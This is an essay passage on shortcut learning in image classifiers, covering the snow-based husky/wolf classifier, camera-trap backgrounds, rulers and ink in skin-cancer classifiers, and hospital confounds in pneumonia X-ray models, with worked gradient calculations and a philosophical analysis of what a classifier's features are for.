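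Even one of the experimenters seems to have helped spread the idea that the classifier learned to recognise snow by accident. UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017) advertises an account of a talk by Sameer Singh, the paper's second author, in which a student's classifier "seemed to work—at first". In the full account, from UCI Applied Innovation, the "seemingly accurate" classifier turns out to be recognising snow, with no mention that the student had been asked to build such a classifier or had planned it. The reporter, rather than Singh, may have left this out.

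Scholarly retellings have the same gap. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) presents the case as a typical example of undesired bias, in which researchers trained a neural network that had "reasonable accuracy" but relied on snow. Ribeiro and his co-authors reported no accuracy and trained only a logistic regression. *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a blog post by the software company Aveni, dates Ribeiro's paper to 2017, describes the classifier as having high accuracy at first, and places the snow behind the huskies.

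These retellings describe an experiment on human judgement as an accident, and an accident would be evidence about what training tends to do. They also get the makers' intention wrong, which matters for deciding what the classifier was for.

### A reproduction in Utrecht

Van Busschbach's bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (2023), recreated the experiment with new photographs from Google Images. The training set had 10 wolves with snow in the lower half of the picture and 10 huskies without it, and the test set had 5 more of each, chosen by the same rule. The main difference from the original was that the logistic regression used the red, green and blue values of every pixel instead of features from an Inception network.

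The classifier got 7 of the 10 test photographs right. It called two huskies wolves and one wolf a husky. A perfect snow detector would have scored 10 out of 10, because the test photographs followed the same pattern as the training ones, so this classifier had learned a rougher rule. The thesis suggests that it needed a large enough area of white in the right places to label a photograph a wolf. The photograph of the misclassified wolf had only a little white at the bottom.

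LIME explained the classifier's labels for three photographs. For a wolf on snow, and for a husky on snow that the classifier had labelled a wolf, most of the highlighted segments were snow. For an ordinary husky, every segment had a coefficient of zero. Covering parts of that picture in grey never added white, so the classifier labelled every altered copy "husky" and LIME had no variation to explain.

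One highlighted segment in the wolf picture was the animal's brown leg. All the training wolves were brown, and most had some part of their body at that spot in the frame. So the photographs, chosen for a single correlate, contained at least one more that the person who chose them hadn't noticed, and this one was a feature of the wolf itself.

LIME's explanations also changed somewhat with the random seed and with the covering colour. Using black instead of grey changed which segments of the wolf picture had the highest weights. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, found a much larger effect of covering colour in the original paper's photograph of a husky on snow. The complete Inception v3 network classified it as an "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When every segment but one was covered with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%. When the same segments were covered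 in black, it fell to 9%, and the top answer became "Siberian husky".

For this reason, Sokol and Flach doubt that snow was as important as the original paper suggested. A patch of snow covered with its own average colour turns off-white and still looks like snow, so the altered copies don't test what happens when the snow is gone. But Sokol and Flach were testing a different classifier. Their objection also seems to support the opposite conclusion, since a test that fails to remove the snow should make snow look less important than it is. And the strongest evidence for the snow rule came from the 60 extra photographs, not from LIME. In those photographs, the classifier's answers depended on the background and not on the animal.

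### The first weight update

The effect of hand-picking the photographs shows up in the arithmetic of training. Suppose that the 20 training photographs were 10 wolves and 10 huskies. The rule is the one from the stars and moons calculation with the sign reversed, which gives the gradient of the loss. For each feature's weight, it is the sum over all the training pictures of

(p − y) × x

where y is now 1 for wolf and 0 for husky, and x is 1 if the picture has the feature and 0 if not. A negative gradient makes the weight grow.

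If all the weights start at zero, every picture initially gets a score of 0.5. Each wolf that has a given feature then contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to the gradient for that feature's weight, and each husky that has it contributes +0.5. As an example, one imaginary feature responds to snow, another responds to a long muzzle but is unreliable, and a third responds to wolves without error.

| Feature | Wolves with it | Huskies with it | Gradient |
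|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| Muzzle | 7 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Perfect wolf feature | 10 | 0 | −5 |

Snow gets twice the push that the muzzle gets, even though the muzzle belongs to the animal and the snow doesn't.

The gap between the snow and muzzle weights widens on the next step. Suppose the classifier has only these two features and each weight moves by 0.2 times its gradient, so the snow weight becomes 1 and the muzzle weight 0.5. (The constant term in logistic regression stays at zero on this first step because the 10 wolves and 10 huskies cancel out.) The 7 wolves with both features now score 0.82, the 3 wolves with snow alone score 0.73, and the 2 huskies with long muzzles score 0.62. The new gradient for snow is about −2.08, while for the muzzle it is 7 × (0.818 − 1) + 2 × 0.622, or about −0.03. Snow has already raised the wolves' scores, so the two long-muzzled huskies now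 nearly cancel the wolves' upward effect on the muzzle weight, which almost stops changing after one step.

The perfect wolf feature has the same value as the snow feature on all 20 photographs, so if both are available, they get the same gradient at every step and always have the same weight. After long training, the constant term settles at a value that puts the wolves' scores as far above 0.5 as the huskies' scores are below it. A wolf on snow has both features, and a husky without snow has neither. A husky on snow has only the snow feature, so its score is halfway between theirs, at 0.5.

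Training selects for a property only if that property made the difference. In these 20 photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so swapping one feature for the other would leave every output and the loss unchanged. The labels and the loss therefore cannot determine whether training selected for tracking wolves or for tracking snow.

Adding one husky on snow to the training set breaks the tie between the snow feature and the perfect wolf feature. The new picture contributes +0.5 to the snow feature's gradient, which goes from −5 to −4.5. The perfect wolf feature is absent from the picture, so its gradient stays at −5. Each further husky on snow adds another +0.5 to the snow gradient. After five such pictures, it is −2.5, the same as the muzzle's (if none of the new huskies has a long muzzle), and after ten it is zero. Researchers later built benchmark datasets in the same way,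 with a strong correlation and a few exceptions, and the best known is Waterbirds.

A critic could answer that the tie was never real, because we can work out how a photo of a husky in snow would have changed the weights without adding one to the training set. Similarly, we know that a small red ball would have fallen through Sober's toy even if the toy contains none. The reply is fair, but it depends on facts beyond the labels and the loss, namely which features the classifier had available and what each of them responds to.

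### Could it have detected wolves at all?

The calculation assumed a perfect wolf feature, but the real classifier probably had nothing like it. At the first max-pooling layer, a network's features respond to an edge, a texture or a colour, for example, in one small patch. Logistic regression can only add these responses up, so it cannot check that two pointed ears sit above a long muzzle wherever the animal is standing. It could learn that the lower part of the picture is pale, because that takes only a sum over patches in fixed places.

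Later layers of the network do contain the information needed to recognise the animal, since Sokol and Flach found that the complete Inception v3 classified the same photograph as a breed of sled dog despite the snow. Ribeiro and his co-authors don't explain why they chose such an early layer, but that choice made the classifier very likely to learn the background, possibly as much as the choice of photographs did.

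A supporter of selected-effect functions can use this to settle what the loss left open. As with the frog's eyes, selection can't favour a wolf feature that isn't among the candidates. If only features for pale patches were available to fit the labels, training selected for responding to pale patches. This argument doesn't bind Millikan's account, on which a signal that responds only to snow could still mean "wolf". But nobody relied on this classifier to find wolves, so its only success was matching the labels.

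"Snow" may not be the right word either. Ribeiro and his co-authors also mention light backgrounds, and a pale beach might well have had the same effect as a snowfield. The 20 photographs, as described, don't separate snow from brightness near the bottom of the image. So even after we rule out wolves, the classifier's function is uncertain in the same way as the frog's.

### Whose intention counts

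According to Ribeiro, the classifier's makers wanted it to detect snow. They chose the photographs so that the label "wolf" would work as a label for snow. If an artifact's function is whatever its makers intend, then strictly snow was the target and wolves were the correlate, which is the reverse of how people usually describe the case. The classifier did what its makers wanted when it called a husky on snow a wolf.

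The experimenters wanted a classifier with a flaw for the students to detect, so one that recognised wolves would have been useless to them. The paper does describe the task as distinguishing wolves from huskies, and the experimenters told the students that the classifier did this. One could say that they intended a wolf classifier and also intended it to be a bad one. But a bank that prints fake notes to train its cashiers to spot them hasn't tried to make real money and failed, and the experimenters' classifier had much the same purpose as those notes.

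At first, the students knew only the classifier's label and its answers, and 10 of them were willing to trust it to identify wolves. If a thing's function depended on what its users thought it was for, the classifier's function would have been to detect wolves until the explanations appeared, and for some students it would have stayed that way afterwards. That seems wrong, because the students were mistaken about the function and weren't in a position to decide it.

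If a classifier's function is what its makers intended, this one was for detecting snow. On a selected-effect account, its function was to detect either snow or pale patches. The two accounts agree closely because the experimenters wanted a snow detector and chose training data that would select for one, much as a breeder selects for a trait. This famous case of shortcut learning is therefore a poor example of a gap between intended and acquired function, which arises only when the training data select for something the makers didn't intend.

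### Animals in unfamiliar places

Wildlife cameras provide a case where nobody planned the correlation. Biologists photograph animals with camera traps, which the animals trigger as they pass, and use classifiers to sort the pictures by species. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Sara Beery and her co-authors assembled pictures from 20 of these cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses how to frame the animal.

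This set-up makes the background easy to learn. If one camera mostly photographs bobcats, the rocks and bushes in front of it are a good cue for "bobcat" in new pictures from that camera, but useless at another site. Beery's team therefore trained a classifier, Inception-v3, on pictures from some locations and tested it on new pictures from those locations and on pictures from locations not used in training.

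| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Given the whole picture, the classifier made 2.2 times as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. Cropping the picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, cut the errors roughly in half in both places. That is good evidence that the background was interfering with classification. But with cropped pictures the classifier still made 2.4 times as many errors at new locations, so reliance on scenery can't be the whole explanation for the gap. A crop usually keeps a little ground around the animal, and a new site can also bring different light, distances and viewing angles.

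People often cite this paper for a figure showing the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service, gave to three photographs of cows. The service did badly on the cows on a beach. The figure illustrates the problem well, but it covers only three pictures and the public can't inspect the service's training data, so the evidence is the camera trap results.

Here the makers clearly wanted the classifier to identify the species. The labels recorded the species, and no one picked pictures to reward anything else. The correlation between place and species is also unlikely to be perfect, since animals move around and cameras photograph more than one species. Each exception, like the snowy husky in the calculation, weakens the training pressure to use the background. The classifier would have learned to use places only because they still predicted the labels well enough to help.

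Later work found the problem hard to remove. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region, both because the background changes and because the classifier meets species it has never seen. They proposed first running a detector that finds any animal, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region. The detector deals with some of the background, and the new training is needed because the old classifier won't transfer as it is. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes a competition that asked entrants to train on one region and test on another where the species only partly overlapped. It concluded that the best methods of the time couldn't handle this.

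Researchers still use Beery's pictures for this purpose. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife model on them and on pictures from the African savanna, to test how well it performs when the continent changes. An automatic animal detector cropped the savanna pictures, so preparing the data now includes locating the animal.

None of these tests measures how changing the background of a single picture affects the score. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) reports an experiment closer to that, again with sled dogs. The experiment examined how an image classifier separates Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, which look very similar. Most of the visual patterns that mattered for the husky class were parts of a dog's head, but two of them, grass and the tops of human heads, have nothing to do with a dog's breed.

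Pasting a person into the lower right corner of 60 pictures lowered the average husky score from 0.377 to 0.265. The average malamute score was also 0.265, so the classifier no longer favoured either breed on average. A blank patch in the same place lowered the husky score only to 0.342, so most of the fall came from the person rather than from covering part of the dog.

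## Skin cancer, rulers and surgical ink

The best-known medical example of shortcut learning is a skin cancer classifier that treated rulers as a sign of malignancy. Dermatologists often place a small ruler beside a mole to record its size, and they draw on the skin with surgical ink to show where to cut. They do this more often with lesions that worry them, so rulers and ink can correlate with cancer in a collection of photographs. Unlike the snow in photographs of wolves and huskies, a ruler is usually there because a clinician was concerned about the lesion.

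### Where the ruler story comes from

Many accounts credit the ruler finding to a 2017 *Nature* paper by Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford, which the review *What is AI?* calls a landmark study. The team trained a network on about 129,000 photographs of skin conditions and reported that it distinguished cancers from harmless lesions as well as 21 dermatologists did.

The remark about rulers came a year later, in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a short reply to two letters about automated diagnosis. Three of its five authors had also worked on the 2017 classifier. In the passage that later writers quote, Narla and colleagues say that their algorithm seemed more likely to classify pictures with rulers as malignant, and that pictures with rulers in their dataset were more likely to be malignant. The passage has no count of rulers, no error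 rate and no comparison of the same lesion with and without a ruler, and the abstract doesn't mention rulers.

A classifier that calls lesions photographed with rulers malignant more often than others is not necessarily relying on the rulers. Suppose that 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant and 20% of the others are. A classifier that ignores rulers and never makes a mistake will call pictures with rulers malignant three times as often as pictures without them. The Stanford group's explanation is plausible, and they may have had better evidence than they published. But showing that a classifier relies on rulers requires changing the ruler while keeping the lesion the same.

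### The same moles with and without ink

In 2019, a group at Heidelberg University led by Julia Winkler tested how surgical ink affects Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier approved for sale in Europe. They used 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They gave the classifier images of each lesion without ink, with violet ink on the surrounding skin, and with the ink cropped out.

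In the table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier labelled as melanoma, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it labelled as harmless. The counts follow from the percentages.

| | Melanomas caught | Sensitivity | False alarms among harmless moles | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 95.7% | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 100% | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
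| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 100% | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink added 41 false alarms but lowered the AUC by less than 0.05, because the AUC measures only how lesions rank, while the diagnosis depends on whether a lesion's score passes a fixed threshold. For example, at a threshold of 0.50, the classifier correctly diagnoses a harmless mole that scores 0.30 and a melanoma that scores 0.60. If ink multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4.5 for both, the scores rise to 0.66 and 0.87, and the classifier calls both lesions melanoma. The melanoma still ranks higher, so if every lesion in a set has ink, the AUC stays the same.

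The classifier caught 22 of the 23 melanomas in images without ink, so it had some ability to recognise melanoma apart from its response to ink.

Cropping the ink out of the marked pictures left fewer false alarms than there were on pictures that never had ink. Something else around the moles may have been raising their scores, or the classifier may do better when a mole fills more of the frame. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) point out in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping to avoid cutting away something important.

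### Scale bars

Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with scale bars, the printed rulers in many dermoscopic images (magnified pictures taken with a skin microscope). They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, and ran the same commercial classifier. Without a scale bar, it detected 20 melanomas and classified 94 moles as harmless, a specificity of 87.9%.

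None of the six types of scale bar significantly changed the sensitivity, but four cut the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst one, the classifier labeled every harmless mole a melanoma. The 2018 letter lacked such measurements, although these come from a different classifier.

A ruler can be a legitimate cue. Dermatologists consider a lesion's diameter because melanomas tend to be larger than benign moles, and a photograph doesn't show the diameter unless something in it gives the scale. A network could in principle use the ruler to measure the lesion. If it did, the ruler's manufacturer should matter little, but the manufacturer had a very large effect in this experiment.

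### Did training reward the ink, or does ink look like melanoma?

Both Heidelberg studies changed the images without changing the training, so they show that marks raise the score but not why. The usual explanation is that marks were correlated with melanoma in the training data. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the network and its more than 150,000 training images are proprietary.

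Ink, at least, might also trigger a feature by accident, even if no training picture had any ink in it. Violet ink and melanoma are both dark pigment on skin, so a feature that training selected for responding to irregular dark pigment might respond to ink too. The feature's function depends on which explanation is right. If ink tended to appear with melanoma in training, the feature may have the function of detecting ink. If ink merely resembles the pigment, the feature is for detecting pigment and responds to ink by mistake, much as the frog's cells respond by mistake to a dark pellet if they are for detecting food.

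Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, tried to separate these explanations. They had 12,563 ordinary photographs of skin lesions, sorted into seven diagnoses that laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed. About two-thirds contained ink, because doctors had marked where to take the biopsy. The share with ink varied by diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Pictures with ink |
|---|---|
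| Actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch) | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% |
| Other | 66% |
| Melanoma | 58% |
| Seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) | 58% |
| Nevus (an ordinary mole) | 48% |

They trained one network on this collection and another on a version in which 66% of the pictures in every class had ink. They then averaged each network's heatmaps over all the inked pixels in the test pictures. In the network trained on the original collection, ink seemed to count most as evidence for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. The variation between diagnoses was 0.007 in that network and 0.003 in the one trained on balanced ink, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

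It is hard to see how the correlation alone could have taught the network that ink means melanoma, because melanoma pictures had ink more often than pictures of ordinary moles but less often than those of most other diagnoses. A network with seven equally common classes starts by giving each a score of 1/7. As in the stars and moons example, the first update to the weight between an ink feature and a diagnosis is then proportional to the share of that diagnosis's pictures with ink minus the average share, 64%. This difference is +12 percentage points for actinic keratosis, +10 for basal cell carcinoma and −6 for melanoma, so at the start of training the correlation would push the network to count ink against melanoma.

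This calculation covers only one step and one feature, and later steps can change the result. But it fits what Pfau and colleagues suggest about melanoma and seborrheic keratosis: that ink looks like skin pigment. They reached this explanation by elimination and say that it needs further experiments. Their explanation also rests on heatmaps, which are poor evidence of what a network uses.

Pfau and colleagues blanked everything except the ink and trained a new network on these images. Its accuracy was 28%, no better than always guessing the most common diagnosis, so the ink's shape and colour were almost useless for prediction. They also gave the blanked images to the two earlier networks. The one trained on the original collection kept its diagnosis for 52% of the images even though the lesion was gone. The one trained on balanced ink switched to "Other" for 79% of them. Pfau and colleagues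 consider this the better behaviour because "Other" is the closest these networks can get to giving no diagnosis.

### Diagnosing pictures without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) asked how much everything around a lesion, including ink and rulers, reveals about the lesion. They trained and tested networks on pictures with the lesion removed in three increasingly drastic ways. They first blacked out the lesion but kept its outline, then covered it with a black box, and then enlarged the box to cover about 70% of the picture.

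They used 2,594 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection of images from clinics around the world, and 872 from an atlas for teaching dermatologists. A follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), lists the AUCs.

| What the network saw | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.863 | 0.835 |
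| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Box over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.715 |

Completely black pictures gave an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level, as expected. With the largest box, the networks still scored above the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had averaged in an earlier study. That comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, who had judged a different set of 100 pictures. The atlas in particular seems to contain many textbook cases, since a standard seven-point checklist reaches an AUC of 0.917 on it.

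Some medical information probably survived as well. Bissoto and colleagues argue that the largest box left nothing a doctor could use. But a lesion too big for the standard box got a bigger one, so the size of the box showed which lesions were largest. The follow-up found that networks trained on boxed pictures relied heavily on the size and position of the lesion.

These networks never saw a lesion in training. Their results show that the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis, but a network that can also see the lesion might make little use of that information. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) cites the experiment as the extreme case of classifiers relying on the background, and readers could easily mistake it for a finding about ordinary classifiers.

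For the 2020 follow-up, researchers looked for the source of this information by checking every picture by hand for seven artefacts: rulers, ink, hair, dark corners, patches on the skin, and the borders and bubbles of the gel that doctors use with the microscope. None had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. Several weak cues might add up to a strong one, but the researchers think it more likely that the information comes from differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

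Rulers and surgical ink were easy for a network to learn. Networks trained to detect them had an AUC of 0.982 for rulers and 0.978 for ink on new ISIC pictures. When a box hid 90% of the picture, the AUCs were still 0.881 and 0.814.

A network trained to diagnose lesions may not group artefacts the way people do. When Bissoto and colleagues looked at which pictures their diagnostic network treated as similar, it seemed to have learned oval silhouettes, which dark corners, gel bubbles, ink marks and the edges of large lesions could all produce. If so, neither "it detects ink" nor "it detects lesions" correctly describes that network's feature.

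### How common the marks are, and attempts to remove them

Researchers still use images that contain rulers and ink. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found rulers in 3,445 of the 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 collection (13.6%), ink in 621 (2.5%) and dark corners in 9,187 (36.3%). They don't break these numbers down by diagnosis, so the audit shows how often rulers appear in the training images but not whether using them would help a network classify lesions.

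This differs greatly from the photographs that Pfau and colleagues used, two-thirds of which had ink. How often marks appear depends on the type of picture a clinic takes and the stage of the patient's treatment.

Winkler's group has suggested that dermatologists stop using such marks in pictures meant for a classifier. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei consider it unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits, and possibly harmful to their work. They favour "unlearning", which leaves the marks in the pictures and tries to stop the network from using them. One version, called Learning Not to Learn, works as follows:

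1. A shared part of the network turns the picture into features.
2. One output uses these features to predict melanoma, and another uses them to predict whether the picture contains a ruler.
3. Training improves the ruler output as usual, but reverses the sign of the gradient that it passes back to the shared part.
4. The shared part therefore changes in whatever direction makes rulers harder to detect, while it still has to support the melanoma output.

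Researchers have to label the rulers in the training pictures for this to work, so it can't remove a cue that nobody has noticed.

Bissoto and colleagues tried this method in 2020 on all seven artefacts at once. They built a "trap", a training set in which the artefacts correlated with malignancy more strongly than usual and a test set in which the correlation was reversed. An ordinary network got an AUC of 0.447 on the trap, worse than guessing, and unlearning raised it only to 0.514. On the teaching atlas, unlearning raised the AUC from 0.722 to 0.760. They concluded that such methods weren't ready.

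Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that seven unlearning outputs may have interfered with one another, so they tried ink and rulers separately. To create a biased network, they removed every benign lesion with ink from the ISIC data and added 20 altered copies of each inked melanoma, so that ink never appeared without cancer. They did much the same with rulers in another training set. They then tested on Winkler's 130 lesions, adding rulers to the images digitally.

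| | AUC without the mark | AUC with the mark | AUC with the mark after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.957 |
| Rulers | 0.999 | 0.831 | 0.958 |

These results are for the best method in each case, which for rulers was a hybrid of two unlearning techniques. Unlearning recovered most of the loss, though neither network did as well as on unmarked pictures. Because the researchers created the correlation themselves, the experiment is good evidence that training on such a correlation can produce a response to rulers and ink. It doesn't show that Winkler's commercial classifier acquired its response this way.

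When they trained on the original ISIC data instead, unlearning the type of camera, which they inferred from image size, helped most. That fits the suspicion in the 2020 study that equipment matters more than the visible artefacts.

Attia and Mukherjee use heatmaps to locate the lesion, replace everything around it with realistic synthetic skin, and then retrain the network. They first had to suppress the rulers, which dominated the heatmaps. They report a nearly fourfold reduction in errors caused by the background, with no loss of accuracy. However, their main tests change the colour of the skin around the lesion, so they provide little evidence about rulers in particular.

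### A cue that carries a clinician's judgement

Suppose that a classifier has learned to respond to rulers because they went with melanoma in its training pictures. The ruler got there, and affected training, through a chain of events:

1. A lesion is malignant or harmless, and this affects how it looks.
2. A clinician looks at it and becomes suspicious or doesn't.
3. If suspicious, the clinician is more likely to put a ruler beside it or mark it with ink.
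4. The feature responds to the mark and raises the classifier's output.
5. Training compares the output with the label, which usually comes from a biopsy if the lesion is malignant.

Clinicians' suspicion affects how a lesion is labelled as well as whether it is marked, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that no one finds suspicious. A melanoma that every clinician overlooked is therefore unlikely to appear in the collection as a melanoma.

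The feature might therefore be for detecting rulers, suspicion, melanoma, or whatever gets the label "melanoma". An invented example helps to tell these apart. A clinician examines 100 melanomas and 900 harmless moles, suspects 90% of the melanomas and 20% of the moles, and puts a ruler beside 80% of the suspected lesions and 10% of the rest.

| | Melanomas (100) | Harmless moles (900) |
|---|---|---|
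| Suspected | 90 | 180 |
| Ruler in the picture | 73 | 216 |
| Suspected, with a ruler | 72 | 144 |

A score based only on the clinician's suspicion would have an AUC of 0.85, and one based only on rulers would have an AUC of 0.745. A ruler is an imperfect sign that the clinician was suspicious, and it carries no other information about melanoma. Among the suspected lesions, for example, rulers appear beside 80% of the melanomas and 80% of the moles.

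Although a ruler indicates that a mole was suspected, the feature is not for detecting suspicion, because training doesn't reward detecting suspicion as such. If it did, the 144 harmless moles that were suspected and had a ruler would count as successes, but each of them lowers the weight of the ruler feature. Suspicion explains why rulers went with melanoma, just as some fact of insect biology explains why small dark moving things are nourishing to frogs, and nobody thinks the frog's cells are for detecting that fact.

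In the Heidelberg experiments, researchers added marks to harmless moles to test the classifier, so the marks no longer indicated suspicion. If the function of the classifier's response was to detect marks, it worked correctly on those pictures. If its function was to detect suspicion or melanoma, the experimenters misled it, just as a bar magnet misleads Dretske's bacteria if their magnets are for finding oxygen-free mud.

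Neander's account gives a less obvious answer here than it did for the frog. Nutritional value doesn't affect the frog's eyes, but melanoma affects the classifier's input, because a clinician worried by a lesion puts a ruler beside it. A defender of the melanoma reading could therefore say that the classifier responds to melanoma by responding to rulers, just as the frog responds to the object by responding to light.

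The weak point in this argument is the clinician. Frogs have their own eyes, but a classifier that uses rulers depends on a clinician to examine the lesion, and without one the ruler feature has no sensitivity to melanoma. It seems more accurate to say that the clinician and the classifier together respond to melanoma, and that the classifier's own contribution is to detect rulers. Similarly, if a clerk who knew nothing about skin sorted photographs into "urgent" and "not urgent" by looking for rulers, the piles would correlate quite well with melanoma, but only the doctors would have detected it.

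On Millikan's account, the signal is about the label if its consumer is the rest of the network, but it could be about melanoma itself if its consumer is a doctor who has come to rely on the score. That doctor may also have put the ruler beside the lesion, however, in which case the score only reflects the doctor's own opinion.

In the invented clinic, 90 of the 270 suspected lesions, or a third, are melanomas. Rulers are about three times as common beside melanomas as beside harmless moles. A doctor who is already suspicious and treats a ruler-based score as an independent second opinion will therefore multiply odds of 1 to 2 by 3 and conclude that the chance of melanoma is about 60%, when it is still 33%. The doctor's past successes with such a score would be hard to credit to the score, because the doctor's suspicion alone would have explained them. On Millikan's account, that leaves little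 basis for saying the score has a function of its own.

A classifier would be most useful for the 10 melanomas that the clinician didn't suspect. Only one of them has a ruler beside it, so a classifier that relies on rulers would give the other nine a lower score.

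## Pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from

Some hospitals treat far more people with pneumonia than others, and a neural network can identify the hospital from almost any part of a chest X-ray. The hospital can therefore help predict pneumonia, although it doesn't reflect a clinician's opinion of the particular patient, as a ruler in a photograph of a lesion does. In 2018 researchers found strong evidence that networks trained to detect pneumonia use this difference between hospitals. People often retell the study as showing that a network looked at a metal marker instead of the lungs, which is wrong about the marker and much too strong about the lungs.

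### Three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled pneumonia | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% | 46.9 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% | 63.2 |
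| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% | 49.6 |

The labels came from radiologists' written reports. Software extracted them at NIH and Mount Sinai, and people extracted them at Indiana. The researchers trained the same kind of network on NIH's X-rays, on Mount Sinai's, and on both together. They then tested each network on patients from those two hospitals who had been left out of training, and on Indiana's X-rays, none of which had been used for training.

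| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 at Indiana, which was new to it. That was the best result any of the three networks got there, and slightly higher than this network's score within either of its own hospitals. (Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885.) The outlier is therefore the network's 0.931 on its own two hospitals combined, although summaries usually describe a fall from 0.931 to 0.815 at a new hospital.

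### How two ordinary scores make an excellent one

An AUC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. When the X-rays come from two hospitals, there are four kinds of pair, depending on which hospital each X-ray came from. The share of each kind can be calculated from each hospital's number of X-rays and pneumonia rate.

| X-ray with pneumonia from | X-ray without pneumonia from | Share of all pairs |
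|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% |
| NIH | NIH | 7% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% |

So in almost three-quarters of the pairs, knowing the hospital is enough to get the order right. Suppose a program ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and used the lungs only to rank X-rays within each hospital, which it did as well as the network trained on both hospitals' X-rays. Its AUC would be 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733, or about 0.93. The real network also scored about 0.93, though it may not have worked this way.

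After external review, Zech and colleagues added a ranking that ignored the images and scored each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate. It had an AUC of 0.861. They also set thresholds to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. At these thresholds, the network trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled set, but only 23% within NIH.

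Researchers now use this ranking by source as a check in other fields. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) applies it to speech recordings from several collections. Ranking people by collection alone gave an AUC of 0.697 for depression, which fell to 0.501 once each collection had the same share of depressed speakers. Another remedy is to calculate the AUC within each source and combine the results, as in *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026). *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of pancreas scans from seven centres, gives both the pooled AUC and the average across centres.

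A high pooled AUC doesn't prove that a network has learned which hospital has more pneumonia. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that, and it still had an AUC of 0.862 on the pooled X-rays. Mount Sinai's patients were older and sicker (46% of their X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, against 12% at NIH), so a network that looked only at the patients might well have given them higher pneumonia scores.

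### Changing the pneumonia rate and little else

To test whether the link between hospital and pneumonia mattered, Zech and colleagues built five new training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall and equal rates in men and women. The sets differed in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals. The column for hospital alone in this table is calculated from those splits.

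| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC on both pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

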